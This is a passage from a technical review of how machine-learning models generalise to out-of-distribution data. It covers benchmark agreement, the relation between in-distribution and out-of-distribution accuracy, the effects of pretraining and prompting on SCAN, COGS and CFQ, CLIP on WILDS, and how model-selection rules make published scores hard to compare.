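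One possible cause is that the splits test different abilities, such as handling longer sequences or using a word in a new role. If so, splits of the same type should agree even when they come from different datasets. They agreed only weakly, with an average τ of 0.32, while different types of split from the same dataset agreed slightly better, at 0.38. Sun and colleagues also made a length split for COGS. Its τ with SCAN's length split was 0.01, so a model's rank on one did not predict its rank on the other.

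The datasets written by people agreed better with each other (0.54) than SCAN and COGS did (0.22). Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached a τ of 0.7, and none of these paired SCAN with COGS. Five of the ten included a random split, so some of the agreement may reflect the general quality of the models rather than anything specific to composition.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a way to remove this influence. For each OOD test set, the researchers use a regression to predict models' scores from their ID scores, then correlate the residuals across test sets. Two OOD tests agree by this measure only if models that do better than expected on one also do better than expected on the other. Sun and colleagues did not make this correction, so even their modest average of 0.22 may overstate how much the OOD tests have in common.

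The study ranked only six models, and some of the SCAN scores are so low that their order means little. BART, the transformer and Neural-BTG are within 1.4 points of each other on MCD1. Sun and colleagues found no relation between the average accuracy on two splits and how closely the splits agreed, so low scores don't seem to explain the overall result, though they could still affect particular pairs of splits. The study's four datasets did not include CFQ, gSCAN or WILDS.

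### Predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy

In image classification, accuracy on an ordinary ID test can be a good guide to OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On many datasets, the models lay close to a straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. For FMoW, a satellite image dataset in WILDS, a line through 162 models accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.984), even though the OOD score is accuracy in the worst region.

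Theory had not led researchers to expect this. The usual result says that

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d,

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of examples. In SCAN's "jump" split, longer commands with "jump" have probability 0 in training and 1 in the test, so d is 1. The formula then allows any gap between 0 and 100 points. It sets a limit without predicting where a model will fall within it.

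The lines that Miller and colleagues found are straight on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a share a of a standard normal distribution lies. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as one from 50% to 61%. Suppose, for illustration, that the models for some dataset lie on the line

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.5.

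A model with 60% ID accuracy then has about 40% OOD accuracy, one with 95% has 87%, and one with 99% has 97%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 and then to 2, although the shift is the same for all three. A dataset like this has no single gap, and a method that reduces the gap may simply have produced a better model. To show that a method helps specifically with the shift, its developers would need models that lie above the line relating ID to OOD accuracy.

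Miller and colleagues found that changing model size, training time or the amount of training data usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. The pattern was weaker for iWildCam models trained from scratch (R² = 0.54) and less regular in a version of that dataset with a different ID split. It broke down on Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten runs did not remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

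How well ID accuracy predicts OOD performance seems to depend on the type of shift. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), ID accuracy was the best predictor of how well image classifiers handled blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of familiar images. When the test images showed other classes of object, ID accuracy was a weak predictor, and the geometry of the networks' internal representations of ID images predicted performance much more consistently. Two models with the same ID accuracy can therefore have learned quite different things, and the difference shows in their OOD scores only under some shifts.

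Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a close fit to the line is a defect in a benchmark. Their argument starts from spurious correlations, which are regularities in the training data that help a model there but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's article about their work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives the example of a model used to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as a treatment, so the model learned to detect the tube.

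Suppose that one model uses only the lung and gets 85% right everywhere. A second model also uses the tube and gets 95% right at the original hospital, but only 70% among patients who have not yet been treated. The second model has the better ID score but the worse OOD score. If a test set contained shifts like this, higher ID accuracy would no longer reliably go with higher OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears when these conditions hold. They found that most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still show the correlation. According to Stanford HAI, these datasets came from WILDS and an older collection called DomainBed.

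This could help explain why IRM and similar methods rarely beat ERM in WILDS. They are designed to stop a model from using features whose relationship to the label changes between domains. If those features still predict the label at the test hospital or in the test year, a model that ignores them will be less accurate.

Whether such a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. Koh and colleagues set out to collect shifts that occur in practice, whatever causes the loss of accuracy. For that purpose, it is useful to know that a better ordinary model of satellite images also does better on later images. But if ordinary improvements raise the score on FMoW, a high score is poor evidence that a model has stopped relying on shortcuts.

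The absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can break the pattern, and can even make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. A dataset with many wrong labels might therefore pass the test that Salaudeen and colleagues propose. This matters for datasets such as CivilComments, where people may disagree about the labels.

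A linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy can also hide the opposite trend within part of a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search OOD test sets for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. In some benchmarks, it found a subset of such examples that made up more than half of the test set. Because the algorithm looks for exactly this pattern, it would probably find a few such examples by chance. Chance is less likely to explain subsets this large, and the researchers report that the examples in a subset also have something meaningful in common. COGS's overall score can hide failures in a similar way, since it can be in the eighties while a model fails every structural case.

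On the compositional benchmarks, ID accuracy varies too little between models to predict OOD accuracy well. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the five models other than Neural-BTG all scored between 99.1% and 99.7% on COGS's ID test, but their OOD scores ranged from 14.8% to 82.9%.

The small differences in ID accuracy happened to match the order of the OOD scores. The bidirectional LSTM was lowest on both, followed by the LSTM and the transformer, and then by BART and T5, which tied on the ID test. But 0.2 points is only six of the 3,000 test sentences, roughly the uncertainty expected from a sample of that size. The order also differed in Kim and Linzen's original experiments, where the transformer had the lowest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy. On SCAN, T5 had the lowest random-split score of the same five models (94.9%) but scored 95.0% on "jump", where none of the others reached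 1%.

A harder ID test would make the question easier to study. The LSTM and the transformer were 3 points apart on the whole COGS ID test, but 55 points apart on its outputs longer than 95 tokens. The LSTM was also the only one of the two to get a measurable share of the deeper prepositional phrases right.

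## What pretraining does to the held-out test

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, the smallest T5 handled 84.1% of SCAN's "jump" commands correctly with pretraining and 1.4% without it. T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of English web text, where "jump" must occur in many phrases. Benchmark designers choose the training set but cannot control what a model was pretrained on, so a combination missing from the training set may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

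Pretraining is a first round of training on a large, general dataset, often by predicting missing words. Developers then adapt the model to a particular task through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning continues to train the model's weights on the benchmark's training set. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and instead puts a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives as input.

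Pretraining can affect an OOD test in three ways. The model may have read the test examples and their answers, which researchers call contamination. It may have read the held-out words in the positions that the benchmark withholds, such as "hedgehog" as an object. Or it may have learned a useful skill from other material, for instance that most nouns can be both subjects and objects. After contamination, a good score is almost no evidence of generalisation. Exposure to the held-out words breaks the designers' assumption that the model has not seen them in those positions. A general skill doesn't break that assumption, but the score then reflects the pretraining as well as the benchmark's training set.

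T5 was pretrained on C4, a collection of web pages that dates from 2019. Kim and Linzen published COGS later, so it cannot have contaminated T5's pretraining data. The training data of later models such as Codex and PaLM could have included online copies of SCAN, CFQ and COGS.

### Real words and invented words

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, tested how much T5 benefits from having seen COGS's held-out words in pretraining. In one version of the dataset, they replaced these words with invented strings, so that "Emma liked the hedgehog" became "Emma liked the bahufowu", and checked that the strings did not occur in C4. In another version, they replaced each word with a new entry in T5's vocabulary. The model represents every entry by a list of numbers called an embedding, and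 the new entries' embeddings had not been pretrained.

A control set of 12,000 sentences uses the held-out words only in the kind of position they had in training. For example, if "hedgehog" was a subject in training, it is also a subject in the control set. The control measures how well T5 handles these words in a familiar role.

| Held-out words | Control: familiar role | Lexical cases: new role | All 21 cases |
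|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
| New entries, random embeddings | 79.3% | 36.8% | 32.3% |
| New entries, average of existing embeddings | 37.9% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier results overestimated T5's compositional generalisation. They put the overestimate at 14 to 19 points using the invented strings and about 51 points using the new entries.

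The control, which tests words in familiar roles, weakens this conclusion for the invented strings. Replacing the words with these strings lowered accuracy as much on the control as on the new roles, and T5 scored slightly higher on the new roles. If T5 had scored well only because "hedgehog" appeared as an object in its pretraining data, the replacement should have hurt the new roles more. T5 seems to have had trouble with the strings themselves, which are split into several pieces and have to be copied into the logical form.

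The new entries provide better evidence. With random embeddings, accuracy was 42 points lower on new roles than on the control, so T5 often failed to reuse a word it could handle in its familiar position. Kim and colleagues checked that the model had learned all the introductory examples. About 97% of its answers on the lexical cases contained a new entry, so it could write them.

Pretraining even lowered accuracy in this setting. A small T5 with no pretraining scored 87.4% on new roles, and the fully pretrained version scored 32.6%. Kim and colleagues describe this as a case where more pretraining data makes a model worse, but the trend is irregular. Accuracy was 60.2% after 50 million tokens of pretraining, 91.8% after 100 million and 84.2% after a billion. The correlation between the amount of data and overall accuracy was weak (ρ = −0.29, p = 0.07). The fully pretrained model was also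 trained on C4 rather than Wikipedia, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of its low score.

Sun and colleagues repeated the word replacement with more models. The pretrained ones lost much of their accuracy, while those trained from scratch did not. This doesn't show why the pretrained models lost accuracy, because a network trained from scratch starts with no familiar words, so "bahufowu" is no more unusual to it than "hedgehog".

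Kim and colleagues argue that keeping the held-out combinations out of the fine-tuning data is not enough to make the test fair, because it would then test whether a model can adapt to a new task, not whether it can work out how to use a word in a way it has never seen. They compare the problem to a famous experiment in which children saw a picture of a "wug" and had to name two of them. If the experimenter had used "slug", a child could have answered "slugs" from memory.

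COGS's structural cases are a different matter, because pretraining hardly helped with them at all.

| Model | Lexical cases | Structural cases |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, from scratch | 51.1% | 0% |
| T5-base, pretrained | 96.3% | 5.3% |
| T5-large, pretrained | 97.1% | 0% |
| T5-XL, pretrained | 82.9% | 0.1% |
| T5-XXL, pretrained | 97.4% | 0.6% |

Subjects with a prepositional phrase, such as "the cake on the table", are common in web text. The models were almost certainly trained on thousands of them and still could not produce the matching logical forms, so exposure during pretraining can't have inflated these scores much. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites similar results for other models, with nearly 90% on the lexical cases and nearly 0% on the structural ones. The structural score rose to about 10% when the logical forms had no variables.

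### Skills learned from other data

In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) pretrained models on text in other languages or on computer code, then fine-tuned them on SCAN and COGS. These models generalised significantly better than models trained from scratch, although both benchmarks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalisation worse. A model pretrained only on French has hardly seen the word "hedgehog", so exposure to the held-out words cannot explain all of the benefit. The result for code is less clear, because programs usually contain English words.

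In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer and colleagues compared T5 with networks designed for composition. One of these, CGPS, closely resembles Russin and colleagues' network with separate streams.

| Split | T5-small, from scratch | T5-small, pretrained | T5-11B, pretrained | CGPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 1.4% | 84.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 5.3% | 31.8% | 49.2% | 83.2% |
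| SCAN, length | 19.4% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 20.3% |
| SCAN, MCD | 0.9% | 6.9% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| CFQ, MCD | 21.4% | 28.0% | 40.9% | 7.1% |

Pretraining helped most with "jump" and less with "around right", and it lowered accuracy on longer action sequences. Furrer and colleagues suggest that it places similar words close together in the model's internal representation, so the model can treat "jump" like "run". Lake and Baroni's network lacked such a representation of "jump". Similar representations are less useful when a whole pattern is new, and they don't help a model produce more actions than it has ever produced. In CFQ, too, pretraining helped only with lengths that occurred in training.

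CGPS did about as well as the largest T5 on "jump", but on CFQ it scored lower than a small T5 that had not been pretrained. Its design suits replacing single words, but this did not help with CFQ's more varied combinations.

### Larger models

The largest T5 in the table has 11 billion parameters. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested models as large as Google's language model PaLM, which has 540 billion. It covered fine-tuning, in-context learning and prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a small set of additional numbers that act as a prompt. Besides COGS and CFQ, it used two datasets of requests written by people.

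Larger fine-tuned models generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. CFQ was the exception, which agrees with the T5 scores reported by Furrer and colleagues. Accuracy rose more consistently with size under prompt tuning and in-context learning, but even the largest PaLM with examples in its prompt usually did worse than a much smaller fine-tuned model.

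One error suggests why size may not help with fine-tuning. The request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team" combines a calendar task with a question about who belongs to the team. The smallest T5 correctly wrote an instruction to look up the team's members. The largest instead titled the meeting "Team Meeting", which kept its answer within the kind of calendar request it had seen in training. Qiu and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models made this type of error more often, while models with few or no changed weights did not show this trend.

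The examples in the prompt also made a large difference. The table gives results for the largest PaLM on development data.

| How the program chose the examples | COGS, ID | COGS, OOD | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the question | 77.1% | 58.8% | 54.8% | 8.0% |
| Similarity to the question, judged by BERT | 85.9% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 7.8% |
| Parts shared with the correct answer | 91.0% | 69.0% | 74.6% | 21.7% |

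The method in the bottom row could not work in practice, because it requires the correct answer in advance. Qiu and colleagues included it to estimate the gain from better examples. The gap on COGS is about 20 points in every row, far less than the 61 points of Kim and Linzen's transformer, but this is partly because PaLM made more mistakes on familiar sentences. It often confused the notations for "a boy", "the boy" and "James", which lowered its score by 29 points. All the scores come from single runs, and the COGS answers had no variables.

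### The gap when examples are in the prompt

Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, measured both ID and OOD accuracy without training any model. They took the questions from either the training or the test set of an MCD1 split, and the examples in the prompt from either the same set or the other one. Write A(S, T) for the accuracy on questions from T with examples from S. Then

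ID = ½ [A(train, train) + A(test, test)]

OOD = ½ [A(test, train) + A(train, test)]

and the relative gap is (ID − OOD) / ID.

The in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) averages each include every set of questions once, so a harder set lowers both alike and the comparison controls for difficulty. Koh and colleagues lacked the data to make this comparison in WILDS, but with in-context learning, ten examples are enough.

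For a pretrained model, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy no longer means quite the same thing. It measures the effect of changing ten examples while everything the model learned in pretraining stays the same. A model that had memorised CFQ during pretraining would have high accuracy on both, so the gap would be small.

Hosseini and colleagues tested models from four families and report that the relative gap tends to shrink as models grow. This trend comes mainly from GeoQuery, the dataset of questions about geography. There is little evidence for it on SCAN and CFQ, because only the two Codex models, which OpenAI had trained partly on code, scored above 1% on them. The larger Codex model averaged 16% OOD on SCAN and the smaller one 2%, but their relative gaps were similar. Increasing the number of examples from one to ten shrank the relative gap on CFQ but widened it on SCAN. Hosseini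 and colleagues also chose the examples to cover the symbols in the correct answer, which requires knowing the answer.

### Least-to-most prompting

Ordinary prompts show the model complete problems with their answers. Least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced, also shows it how to break a problem into easier ones. For the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice", it works as follows:

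1. A first prompt contains eight commands, each with a list of shorter commands that lead up to it. From these examples, the model produces the list "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice", "walk twice".
2. A second prompt contains 14 commands with their actions, most of them with an explanation. A program adds "look right", and the model gives the actions.
3. The program adds this answer to the prompt and asks for "look around right", then for the next command on the list, so that each answer can build on earlier ones.
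4. The program finally asks for the whole command, and the model joins the parts.

The model writes repeated actions in Python notation. "Look around right thrice" becomes ("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3, which a script expands into 24 actions.

Zhou and colleagues tested three of OpenAI's language models on SCAN's length split.

| Model | Examples only | Examples with explanations | Least-to-most |
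|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 16.7% | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| text-davinci-002 (100 commands) | 6.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| code-davinci-001 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 60.7% |

All three methods used the same 14 commands and the same short notation, so the improvement comes from breaking the command down first, not from the notation alone. The best model made 13 mistakes. In six it misread "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven it treated "after" as "and". The low scores with ordinary prompts suggest that the model had not memorised SCAN's answers, at least not in a form that such prompts could bring out.

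However, the prompts supply most of the grammar. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 commands to cover the meaning of everything in SCAN. The eight decompositions show how to split a command at "and" or "after", work out the plain direction before "around", and apply "thrice" last. The model has to apply this procedure to new words and longer commands, but it doesn't have to discover it.

Zhou and colleagues report the same accuracy on all the other splits, but these no longer fully test what they were designed to test. The prompt gives the actions for "jump left" and "jump right thrice", which the "jump" split withholds. The "around right" split is still a partial test, because the prompt never gives the actions for any verb except "turn" with "around right". It does, however, show how to decompose "jump around right" and give the actions for "walk around left". The length split stays closest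 to its original purpose, since no answer in the prompt has more than eight actions. But the method still turns one long answer into several short ones, much as Setzler and colleagues did for gSCAN when they updated the grid after every action.

### The extension to CFQ and COGS

SCAN's phrases have the same meaning wherever they occur, so a model can translate each one separately. In CFQ, a phrase's meaning can depend on the question. "Art director" may mean that someone has this profession or that they were art director of a particular film. CFQ and COGS also have far too many words and relations for one prompt. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method in three ways.

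The model first worked out the sentence's grammatical structure through a series of prompts, with separate ones for clauses, noun phrases, verb phrases and verb forms. The results formed a tree.

A program then used this tree to choose examples from a small pool. For "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed", it looked for training questions with the same pattern of nouns, names and verbs, and for others with the same phrases in similar positions. The pool held 1,000 randomly chosen questions for each CFQ split and 89 hand-picked sentences for COGS. Each prompt contained a fixed list plus 4 to 35 examples from the pool for CFQ, or 1 to 3 for COGS.

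In the last stage, the model translated increasingly complex questions, such as "What was produced by an art director", before translating the full question. These questions are complete sentences, unlike SCAN's fragments, so they give the model the context it needs.

The method scored 95% on CFQ, averaged over the three MCD splits, compared with less than 91% for the best earlier system. It scored 99.2% on COGS's generalisation set. On CFQ, the translation examples came only from the training set of the same split, so they did not include the combinations withheld from that set. This makes the CFQ result better evidence of recombination than the "jump" result on SCAN.

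Drozdov and colleagues stress that they needed only about 1% of CFQ's training data, but this figure excludes what the model learned in pretraining and what it learned about grammar from the prompts. For COGS, the procedure around the model also handled part of what the benchmark tests. It repeatedly prompted the model for the outermost clause beginning with "that" until no such clause was left, so a sentence with 12 nested clauses became 12 similar small tasks. Drozdov and colleagues also used logical forms without variables and added any missing closing brackets before scoring.

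*Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, by Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, describes one of COGS's tasks as so hard that no present-day model makes any progress on it, which can't be true of every method. With 99.2% accuracy, the prompting method made about 168 mistakes on 21,000 sentences. Even if all of them had been in a single case of 1,000 sentences, it would have got 83% of that case right. The parser LeAR had also reached 99% overall. The claim is more plausible for models that have to write COGS's original logical forms in one go, without a built-in or supplied way of breaking sentences down.

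All of these language-model scores come from models released by 2022. They show how pretraining and prompting change the tests, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Image–text models on WILDS

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned images on the web to give matching images and texts similar representations. It can classify an image without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A developer writes a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the one whose representation is closest to the image's.

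A good CLIP score on a new combination is open to the same doubt as a good T5 score. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues created artificial test sets for which they knew which pairings of objects and properties were in a model's training data. Accuracy fell as the pairings became less familiar. Part of CLIP's progress on compositional benchmarks may therefore come from pairings in its training data.

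Web pretraining has helped less than expected on WILDS. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports consistently low zero-shot scores for a CLIP model on iWildCam and FMoW, and large gains from fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues had earlier trained a classifier on CLIP's unchanged features. Its OOD accuracy departed from the usual line relating ID and OOD accuracy on small photographs of everyday objects, but stayed close to that line on FMoW. They suggest that CLIP's training images included many everyday objects but few satellite pictures.

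Fine-tuning can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares it with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the features of training images more than those of OOD images. The last layer adapts to the changed features, so it fits the OOD images badly.

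A very small model can show this. Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂). Pretraining has produced the right feature, x₁ + x₂, and a new last layer multiplies it by a weight v, which starts at 0. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

| Training method | v | Weight of x₁ in the feature | Weight of x₂ in the feature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
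| Fine-tuning with very small steps | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1 | 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ |

Both methods are perfect on the training distribution, where only x₁ matters. Fine-tuning reaches the correct product, 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, by changing v and the weight of x₁ together. Since x₂ is always 0 in training, its weight never changes, and v is now too small for it. Linear probing gets both x₁ and x₂ right in this example because the pretrained feature was already perfect. When the features do not suit the task, linear probing cannot improve them and does worse than fine-tuning on ID data.

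The proposed remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v would already be 2 when fine-tuning began, so no error would be left to distort the feature. In experiments with real networks, this method was more accurate than plain fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data.

Another remedy is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. *AutoFT* (2024) combined this with an automatic search for a better training objective, and reported higher scores than all earlier entries on the WILDS leaderboards for iWildCam and FMoW. The search used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset's OOD validation set, so the objective was chosen using some data from new cameras (iWildCam) and later years (FMoW).

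The 2026 experiments with sparse autoencoders included averages of the original and fine-tuned models. The averages with the best ID accuracy gave the fine-tuned model 80% of the weight on iWildCam and 90% on FMoW, and their OOD gains were limited. This makes sense if the original model is poor at both tasks, since it then has little worth preserving. The new method had the highest OOD score on iWildCam, but a simpler baseline matched it on FMoW.

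*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) also reports better robustness on both datasets, using four versions of CLIP. However, it describes FMoW's test images as coming from 17 countries absent from training, whereas the official split is by year. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a few labelled examples per class made CLIP more accurate, but that iWildCam and FMoW remained difficult. The models were also poor at recognising images from outside the known classes, and better classification did not reliably improve this. These studies from 2025 and 2026 cover only two of the ten WILDS datasets, and neither dataset involves a new hospital or a worst-served group of users.

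## Why published scores are hard to compare

A standard transformer trained from scratch on COGS scored 35% in experiments by Kim and Linzen, 56% in experiments by Sun and colleagues and 81% in experiments by Wu and colleagues. A new method that scores 83% would therefore beat the standard transformer by 48 points or by 2, depending on which paper the baseline comes from. Scores on all five benchmarks depend on how researchers choose a model, how many runs they average and which results they leave out.

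### Choosing a model before the test

Developers use a validation set to choose a network's settings, such as its learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the weights). They also use it to choose a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training. The benchmarks differ on what this set should contain.

Each of CFQ's MCD splits comes with a validation set from the same distribution as the test set, but Keysers and colleagues advise against tuning on it. They tuned their own networks on a random split of CFQ and kept the same settings for every other split, including those of SCAN. Developers who tune on questions with the same new combinations as the test will pick settings that suit those combinations, which leaks information about the test set into the model. The score then measures whether a model can handle a shift it was tuned for, rather than an unknown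 one.

WILDS has an out-of-distribution validation set that differs from the test set. In iWildCam, for example, 32 cameras supply the validation photos and 48 others supply the test photos. Developers can find which settings work well on new cameras without learning anything about the test cameras.

| Data used to choose the model | Example | What the OOD score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | CFQ, COGS | How a model copes with a shift that its developers did not prepare for |
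| Another shifted distribution | WILDS | How a model copes with a new shift after its developers prepared for a similar one |
| Test distribution | A practice that CFQ's designers advise against | How well a method can do on this shift with suitable settings |

A WILDS score and a CFQ score therefore measure different things, even apart from their differences in data and scoring. The WILDS rule is closer to the situation of a company that can test its model at one new hospital before selling it to others. CFQ's rule is stricter, but it works badly if random-split scores are too high to distinguish good settings from bad ones.

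### Training settings on SCAN, CFQ and COGS

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, showed that early stopping based on in-distribution (ID) validation data can greatly lower a model's generalisation score. Kim and Linzen had checked their COGS models on ID validation data every 500 training steps and stopped training after five checks in a row without improvement, a common way to save time and avoid overfitting. But the models soon got almost all the ID sentences right, while their accuracy on the generalisation set was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code, the transformer's accuracy on this set rose from 35% to 65%.

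They reached 81% by further keeping the learning rate constant, changing the scale of the embeddings, and removing label smoothing, which discourages a network from giving any answer a probability of 1. A transformer adds a vector for each word's position to the vector for the word itself, so the scale determines how much the position counts. With three ways of scaling the embeddings, the network scored 100% on ID validation data in all three cases, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation set. The ID scores alone therefore gave no reason to prefer any of the three.

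Similar changes had very different effects on other tests. The table compares earlier transformer results with the best result of Csordás and colleagues.

| Test | Earlier result | Csordás and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, generalisation set | 35% | 81% |
| CFQ, longer queries | about 66% | 81% |
| CFQ, average of the MCD splits | 19% | 20% |
| SCAN, trained on up to 22 actions | 0% | 20% |
| SCAN, trained on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |

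On SCAN, the improvement came mainly from relative position embeddings, which encode the distance between two words instead of each word's position in the sequence. A network with ordinary position embeddings tends to learn that sequences end at certain positions, so it stops too early on longer ones. But the 100% score is for a modified length split. The same networks scored only 20% with the original limit of 22 actions, which also withholds phrases such as "jump around left thrice". Poor settings explain much of the early failure on COGS, but hardly any of the failure on CFQ's MCD splits.

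The 81% on COGS may be slightly too high. COGS has no OOD validation set, so Csordás and colleagues evaluated their changes on the test set and reported the best way of scaling the embeddings. In Keysers and colleagues' terms, the result shows what a transformer can do on a known shift. Csordás and colleagues recognise the danger of overfitting to the test set and propose that new benchmarks include an OOD validation set that is easier than the test set. In a length test, for example, the validation sequences could be longer than the training sequences, and the test sequences longer still.

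Such a validation set would help only if developers used accuracy to choose the checkpoint. Kim and Linzen used the loss, the quantity that training minimises, but on CFQ's first MCD split both the loss and the accuracy rose during training. The loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct output. Suppose p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 on an example the network already gets right, and falls from 0.1 to 0.001 on one it gets wrong. The loss falls by about 0.1 on the first example and rises by 4.6 on the second, although neither answer has changed. The average loss can therefore rise even as the network gets more answers right, because it becomes more confident in its remaining wrong answers.

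### Selection rules for new domains

In domain generalisation, the choice of validation data can decide which method appears to be best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven older image datasets with common code for training and testing. They compared ERM with eight methods that use domain labels, including CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. Each method got 20 random choices of settings for every test domain, and three rules then selected among the resulting models:

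- The training-domain rule picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- The leave-one-out rule withholds each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the withheld domains, and retrains on all of them.
- The test-domain rule picks the model with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

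The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets and results for one of them, Coloured MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to another.

| Selection rule | ERM, seven datasets | Best other method, seven datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
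| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule for choosing settings. On the coloured digits, IRM was 12 points better than ERM when both were tuned on the test domain, but no better when both were tuned on the training domains. Tuning IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would make IRM look 18 points better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

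The averages also depend heavily on the coloured digits. ERM's average is 3.2 points lower with the leave-one-out rule than with the training-domain rule, but about 2.5 of those points come from this one dataset. The table is therefore weak evidence that the leave-one-out rule is a worse way to choose a model for real photographs.

Their ERM results also beat the best results they found in earlier papers on four of the datasets, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. Some of the progress reported over weak baselines may therefore not have come from the new methods. The comparison doesn't show that ERM is better than those methods, since they might also improve with the same changes.

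Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) made a similar check on two WILDS datasets in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*. On FMoW, they reduced the number of images per training step from 64 to 20, raised the learning rate and saved checkpoints more often. ERM's accuracy in the worst region rose to 34.8%, compared with 32.3% in the WILDS paper and 34.6% for Fish, a method designed for domain shift. These figures are averages of three runs, and ERM's standard deviation was more than a point, so the improvement in the worst region is uncertain. Average accuracy varied far less between runs, so its rise from 53.0% to 55.6% is much clearer.

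Irie and colleagues also found that results on iWildCam's OOD validation set poorly predict results on its test set. They selected one checkpoint by validation accuracy and another by validation macro F1. The checkpoint selected by accuracy was 2.5 points more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but 0.4 points less accurate on the test cameras. They point out that the two sets of cameras are also OOD to each other. Half of the cameras photographed fewer than five of the 182 species, so settings that suit the animals at the 32 validation cameras may not suit those at the 48 test cameras.

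iWildCam's test score is imprecise for rare species. Miller and colleagues note that many species have ten or fewer photos in the test set. A few guesses can change the F1 score of such a species a lot, and macro F1 gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

### Variation between runs

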